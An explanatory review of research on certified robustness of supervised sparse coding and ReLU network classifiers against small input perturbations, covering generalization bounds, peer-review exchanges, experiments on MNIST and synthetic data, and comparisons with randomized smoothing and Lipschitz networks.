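The held-out half alone can give a far better estimate of the robust risk of one trained classifier. The classifier does not depend on those 30,000 images, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 95% confidence, the average robust loss on them is within 0.008b of the robust risk, whatever the number of parameters. The exact robust loss is hard to compute, but the certificate provides an upper bound on the error rate under attack if we count an image as an error whenever the classifier gets it wrong or its certified radius does not exceed ν.

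Theorem 4.1 is valuable for how its bound scales. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Overlap between atoms has little effect on the capacity term, which grows by only 13% when η_s rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Raising ν from 0 to 0.02 adds less than 0.00004L to the sensitivity term. Muthukumar and Sulam contrast this weak dependence on ν with two earlier analyses of robust generalization, in which the effect of the attack shrinks only as ν/√m. The true generalization gap may scale differently, since these are properties of an upper bound. The bound also limits only the difference between the two risks, and a stronger attack can raise both.

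### The bound without an adversary

Mehta and Gray had already used the gap to prove a generalization bound for the same kind of classifier without attacks. As Sulam and colleagues describe the 2013 version, the bound scales as √((dp + log(1/δ))/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, and requires a minimum sample size that grows as the gap or λ shrinks. Theorem 4.1 has (d + 1)p in place of dp, so accounting for attacks barely changes the leading rate for classifiers with a sufficient gap.

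Mehta and Gray's proof handles new data through symmetrization, which compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same population. Sulam and colleagues instead use the grid and a real held-out half, which makes their proof simpler but leaves fewer examples for training.

### From the Lasso to other encoders

Both the certificate and the generalization bound rely on the same fact: near a given input, many features stay at zero, and the rest change by a limited amount. Muthukumar and Sulam turn this into a definition that also applies to other encoders. An encoder Φ is sparse local Lipschitz at x if there are a radius r, a factor l and a set of s features such that, for every input x̃ within r of x,

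- all s features in the set are zero for both x and x̃;
- ‖Φ(x̃) − Φ(x)‖₂ ≤ l · ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

In the 2020 paper, s counts the features that may be active, but in the 2022 paper it counts the features that stay at zero. For a model with 256 atoms, s = 20 in the 2020 paper therefore corresponds to s = 236 in the 2022 paper. Raising s in the 2022 paper keeps more features at zero, which lowers l but also shrinks r.

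Their general certificate guarantees the predicted label for perturbations of length up to

min{ r, ρ/(2‖A‖₂ l) }

where A is the matrix of class weights and ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the Lasso encoder, Lemma 7 gives r = τ_s/2 and l = 1/√(1 − η_s), in the 2020 notation. Muthukumar and Sulam describe the 2020 certificate as equivalent to this special case.

Theorem 5.1 and the general certificate have the same form but different constants. Theorem 5.1 divides the margin by c_W, the largest distance between two class weight vectors, which is at most √2‖A‖₂. The general certificate divides it by 2‖A‖₂, so its margin term is smaller by a factor of at least √2. In the four-coordinate example with λ = 0.3, that term is 0.15, compared with 0.212 in Theorem 5.1. Theorem 5.1 is therefore still the better result for sparse coding.

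### ReLU networks

The definition also covers ordinary feed-forward networks with ReLU units. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. A unit with weights u, constant c and input t is inactive if ⟨u, t⟩ + c is zero or negative. To activate it, a perturbation of t must have a length greater than

|⟨u, t⟩ + c| / ‖u‖₂

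This distance plays the role of an atom's slack in the Lasso. To protect s units, Muthukumar and Sulam choose the s with the largest distances, and the smallest of those distances is the layer's radius. The distance does not have to be halved because it does not involve a residual.

Within that radius, the protected units contribute nothing, so the proof can delete their rows from the layer's weight matrix. For example, take a layer with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no constants and the input (0.5, 0). The second unit is inactive, and perturbations up to 0.5 cannot activate it, so only the first row matters. The full matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of √2, but the first row alone stretches it by a factor of at most 1.

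In a deeper network, the inactive units of one layer also remove columns from the next layer's matrix. The factor l for the whole network is the product of the stretching factors of these reduced matrices. Each layer's radius, divided by the product for the layers before it, limits the perturbation allowed at the input. (This is the formula in the paper's Lemma 1. Corollary 1, which applies the lemma to ReLU networks, also divides by the factor of the layer itself. That would make the radius too large if the factor is below 1.)

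Within the resulting radius, the network behaves exactly like a smaller network without the protected units. The smaller network is still non-linear because units outside the protected sets can switch on and off. As with the Lasso, this flexibility helps when a unit is close to its threshold.

The best number of protected units may differ from layer to layer, and two layers of 500 units allow about 250,000 combinations. Muthukumar and Sulam search over the radius instead of trying every combination. For a candidate radius, they protect as many units as possible in each layer and check whether the margin is large enough, then halve the range of candidates. They prove that this choice of protected units is optimal for ReLU networks.

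### Tests on networks

Muthukumar and Sulam report that the local factor l is typically two to three times smaller than the global Lipschitz constant, which they compute from the full weight matrices. They tested the certificate on networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They trained some of the networks with a penalty that pushes the weight vectors in each layer towards orthogonality.

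They compared the share of images the new certificate covered at each radius with the shares for FastLip and RecurJac, two methods that bound how quickly a network's outputs can change near an input. Without the penalty, RecurJac performed best, and the new certificate was comparable to FastLip. With the penalty, the new certificate was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN, while the other two methods became much weaker. Its advantage therefore depends partly on training the network in a way that suits it. The new certificate also took considerably less time to compute.

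### Generalization of networks

Muthukumar and Sulam also extend the generalization bound to ReLU networks. They replace the held-out half with a second set of m unlabelled inputs, so they can train on all the labelled examples. The effect of the attack again shrinks in proportion to 1/m and is multiplied by a product of bounds on the reduced weight matrices. A standard analysis would use the full matrices, whose product can grow exponentially with depth.

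The capacity term still depends on the number of parameters. The MNIST network that Muthukumar and Sulam test has about 647,000 weights and is trained on 55,000 images, so the bound is vacuous for it, as Theorem 4.1 is for the sparse coding model. They acknowledge that their result is vacuous whenever the parameters greatly outnumber the examples. They attribute this to their proof technique and conjecture that other methods from learning theory could remove the dependence.

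They did find evidence that the part of the bound based on inactive units is useful. In networks with one hidden layer, its measure of sensitivity to parameter changes was well below the global measure for moderate attack budgets, and the difference was larger in wider networks. The difference disappeared for large budgets because no units were guaranteed to stay inactive.

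## What the experiments measured

To test their theory, Sulam and colleagues measured the encoder gap on synthetic signals and on images, and attacked classifiers on synthetic data. They also used MNIST to compare their certificate with randomized smoothing, a certification method that works for any classifier.

### Training

For the image models, they minimized

average classification loss + α‖I − DᵀD‖_F² + β‖W‖_F²

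where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The classification loss was cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Every atom has length 1, so the diagonal of I − DᵀD is zero and the first penalty adds up the squared inner products between different atoms. It is smallest when the atoms are orthogonal. The other penalty keeps the class weights small.

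Training requires the gradient of this objective with respect to the dictionary, but the Lasso solution has no general formula to differentiate. Sulam and colleagues therefore replaced the exact solution with 25 iterations of FISTA, a fast algorithm for the Lasso. Each iteration takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, moves every feature towards zero by a fixed amount (stopping at zero), and adds momentum from earlier steps. The gradient can be propagated back through these operations to the dictionary.

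*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* gives the rest of the procedure. The authors first trained the dictionary without labels to reconstruct the images. They then trained the dictionary and class weights together for 35 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128 images, gradually raising λ to its target value. After each update, they rescaled the atoms to length 1.

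The certificate needs an exact solution, so at test time the authors ran FISTA only to find the set A of active atoms. The optimality conditions then give the active features directly:

z_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹ (D_Aᵀx − λ · sign(z_A))

where D_A contains only the active atoms. If FISTA has picked the wrong atoms or signs, the result violates one of the optimality conditions, so an error is easy to detect.

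### The size of the gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora plotted the smallest gap in a collection of inputs against s, for four values of λ on each dataset. The last column of the table gives the λ/2 ceiling for the largest λ.

| Data | Atoms | Values per input | λ | Ceiling on the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 120 | 100 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
| MNIST | 256 | 784 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
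| SVHN | 256 | 3,072 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each synthetic signal combined k = 15 atoms and some Gaussian noise. The guarantee for nearly sparse inputs does not cover these signals, because k is too large. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* gives a coherence of 0.054 for a dictionary of the same size, which permits k only up to 6. No dictionary of that size would permit k above 8, because the Welch bound sets a minimum coherence of 0.041 for 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. The positive gaps at k = 15 are therefore evidence that the encoder gap exists well outside the conditions the proof requires.

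The submitted version of *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* measured the gap on only one real dataset, MNIST. This was Reviewer 2's main worry in the published reviews. The reviewer gave the example of a network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, a defence that works on MNIST but fails elsewhere. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so a small perturbation rarely changes the rounded value, whereas photographs have many pixels near 0.5. Reviewer 1 also wanted more experiments.

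Sulam and colleagues answered with gap measurements on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and wrote that positive gaps appear at "quite small values of s". They also explained why images should have a gap, by comparison with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the atoms were these directions and the encoder kept the s strongest, the gap would depend on how much the data vary along direction s + 1. For images, this variation falls quickly as s grows. (The authors subtract the variance along that direction from λ, but an inner product is comparable to the standard deviation, which is its square root.)

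Reviewer 2 found the explanation convincing and asked the authors to include the new measurements. The published version of *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* shows the curves for CIFAR-10 but not those for SVHN. The area chair judged in the meta-review that the response had settled some of the concerns, and called the reviews by Reviewers 1 and 4 poor in quality.

The new curves only partly address Reviewer 2's question. A certified radius also depends on the margin and the overlap between atoms, but the authors don't report either of these, or classification accuracy, for the SVHN and CIFAR-10 models. A useful certificate requires a positive gap at a small s, but a model with such a gap can still have almost no certified robustness.

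The SVHN and CIFAR-10 dictionaries, like the MNIST one, have fewer atoms than dimensions, so the image experiments do not test overcomplete dictionaries, for which the gap matters most.

### Attacks on synthetic classifiers

To compare the certificate with real attacks, Sulam and colleagues built a two-class problem. They made each input by combining k randomly chosen atoms of the dictionary with coherence 0.054 and scaling the result to length 1. They then drew a random weight vector w, labelled each input by the sign of ⟨w, φ_D(x)⟩, and discarded every input with a margin below 0.05. The classifier uses the same dictionary and w, so its accuracy without an attack is 100%.

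Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora attacked the model with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. Whenever the total perturbation becomes longer than the attack budget ν, the method shortens it to length ν. They tried budgets from 0.01 to 1, where 1 is the length of the input.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora compared the accuracy under attack with the smallest certified radius of any input. No attack within that radius changed a label, as the theorem requires, and the accuracy stayed at 100% for attacks somewhat beyond it. They describe the bound as "somewhat loose".

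The way the data were generated forces the certified radius to be small. A random w in 120 dimensions almost always has a length close to 1, so an input with the minimum margin of 0.05 cannot have a certified radius much above 0.05. Overlap between atoms reduces it further. At s = 10, the coherence-based bound gives 0.05 × √(1 − 9 × 0.054), or about 0.036.

The comparison probably exaggerates how loose the certificate is. A single input close to the decision boundary can set the smallest certified radius, while the accuracy curve falls visibly only after many inputs have changed their label. Projected gradient descent can also miss a perturbation that works. Plotting the share of inputs certified at each radius next to the share that survive an attack of that size would be more informative, because the true robust accuracy lies between the two curves.

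In a second experiment, the two classes were not perfectly separable. The authors looked for a margin that 75% of validation inputs reach, and computed the smallest certified radius among those inputs. Attacks smaller than that radius cannot reduce validation accuracy below 75%.

Reviewer 3 noticed that the measured accuracy in this experiment sometimes rises as the attack budget grows. The true robust accuracy cannot rise, because an adversary with a larger budget can still use every smaller perturbation. The authors replied that the fluctuations are very small, and that finding the worst perturbation is a non-convex problem, which projected gradient descent solves only approximately. This explanation is sound, but it also means that the curve is an upper estimate of the robust accuracy. The authors could have removed the fluctuations by counting an input as broken at a given budget if any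 attack with a smaller budget had succeeded.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing base classifier into a more robust one. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when each coordinate of the input receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so it cannot change the frequency of each label by much.

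Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the standard guarantee. If the most common label has probability p_A, and p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary. The input then lies exactly R from the boundary, and moving it there reduces the probability of its label to one half. With σ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.16 if 95% of the noisy copies receive the same label and about 0.23 if 99% do.

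Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The standard procedure classifies many noisy copies of the image and uses the counts to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, so the guarantee can fail if the sample is unrepresentative. Sulam and colleagues set the probability of this failure to 0.01% per image.

Sampling makes the method computationally demanding. Lin and colleagues write that tight bounds typically require between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the base classifier for each input. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

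### The comparison on MNIST

Sulam and colleagues compared the two methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. They used 200 MNIST test images, sparse coding models with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, and smoothing with σ up to 0.10. They plot the results and call the two methods' certified accuracy "comparable". As the theory predicts, the model with λ = 0.3 can certify larger radii than the one with λ = 0.2 but is less accurate.

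The plots end at a radius of 0.15, so they don't show smoothing's advantage at larger radii. The two sparse coding models cannot certify radii above 0.1 and 0.15, respectively. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 can certify a radius of up to about 0.19 if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, and σ = 0.10 doubles this limit. However, the tighter condition on the gap would raise the sparse coding models' limits to 0.2 and 0.3 without retraining.

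The comparison used only 200 images, which is too few to establish small differences. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points at a certified accuracy of 90% and about seven at 50%.

The choice of base classifier matters more. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier has not seen noisy images in training. Sulam and colleagues do not state which classifier they smoothed or whether they trained it with noise. If they smoothed one trained without noise, the comparison understates the certified accuracy that smoothing could achieve.

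The authors also do not state how they scaled the images. Theorem 4.1 assumes inputs of length at most 1, but an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 9. If they scaled the images down to length 1, a radius of 0.15 corresponds to about 1.4 on the ordinary pixel scale, which would be a large perturbation. If they did not, 0.15 is a small perturbation. For comparison, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a smoothing method, SmoothMix, that certifies 96.9% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.75.

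Scaling also affects how much the noise disturbs the base classifier. On 784 pixels, noise with σ = 0.10 has a length of about 2.8, which is less than a third of the length of an ordinary MNIST image but almost three times the length of an image scaled to length 1. A classifier trained only on clean images would probably struggle with noise that large relative to the image.

The experiment better supports the paper's claims about computation and certainty. Its certificate takes much less computation than smoothing and has no sampling error. It also applies to the trained classifier itself, whereas smoothing replaces that classifier with a new one that needs many runs of the original even to make a prediction. Reviewer 3 listed the reduced computation among the paper's strengths.

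The authors add that smoothing requires a different smoothed model for each level of certified accuracy, while their own model is left unmodified. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because they had to train a second model, with a larger λ, to raise the limit on what they could certify. A user of smoothing can also change σ without retraining, although the results are better if the model was trained with matching noise.

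The MNIST comparison shows that the certificate gives non-trivial radii on real images with little computation. It does not show that sparse coding matches a well-tuned smoothed classifier. The authors report no attacks on the MNIST models, so the experiment also does not show how far the models' true robustness exceeds the certified radii. They report no certified accuracy for CIFAR-10.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

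Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks are now the leading methods for Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). A Lipschitz network limits how much its outputs can change when the input changes, so it can certify an image in a single run. The largest models in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reach a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, they reach 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing does better at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, where the method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* certifies 64% of images by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification.
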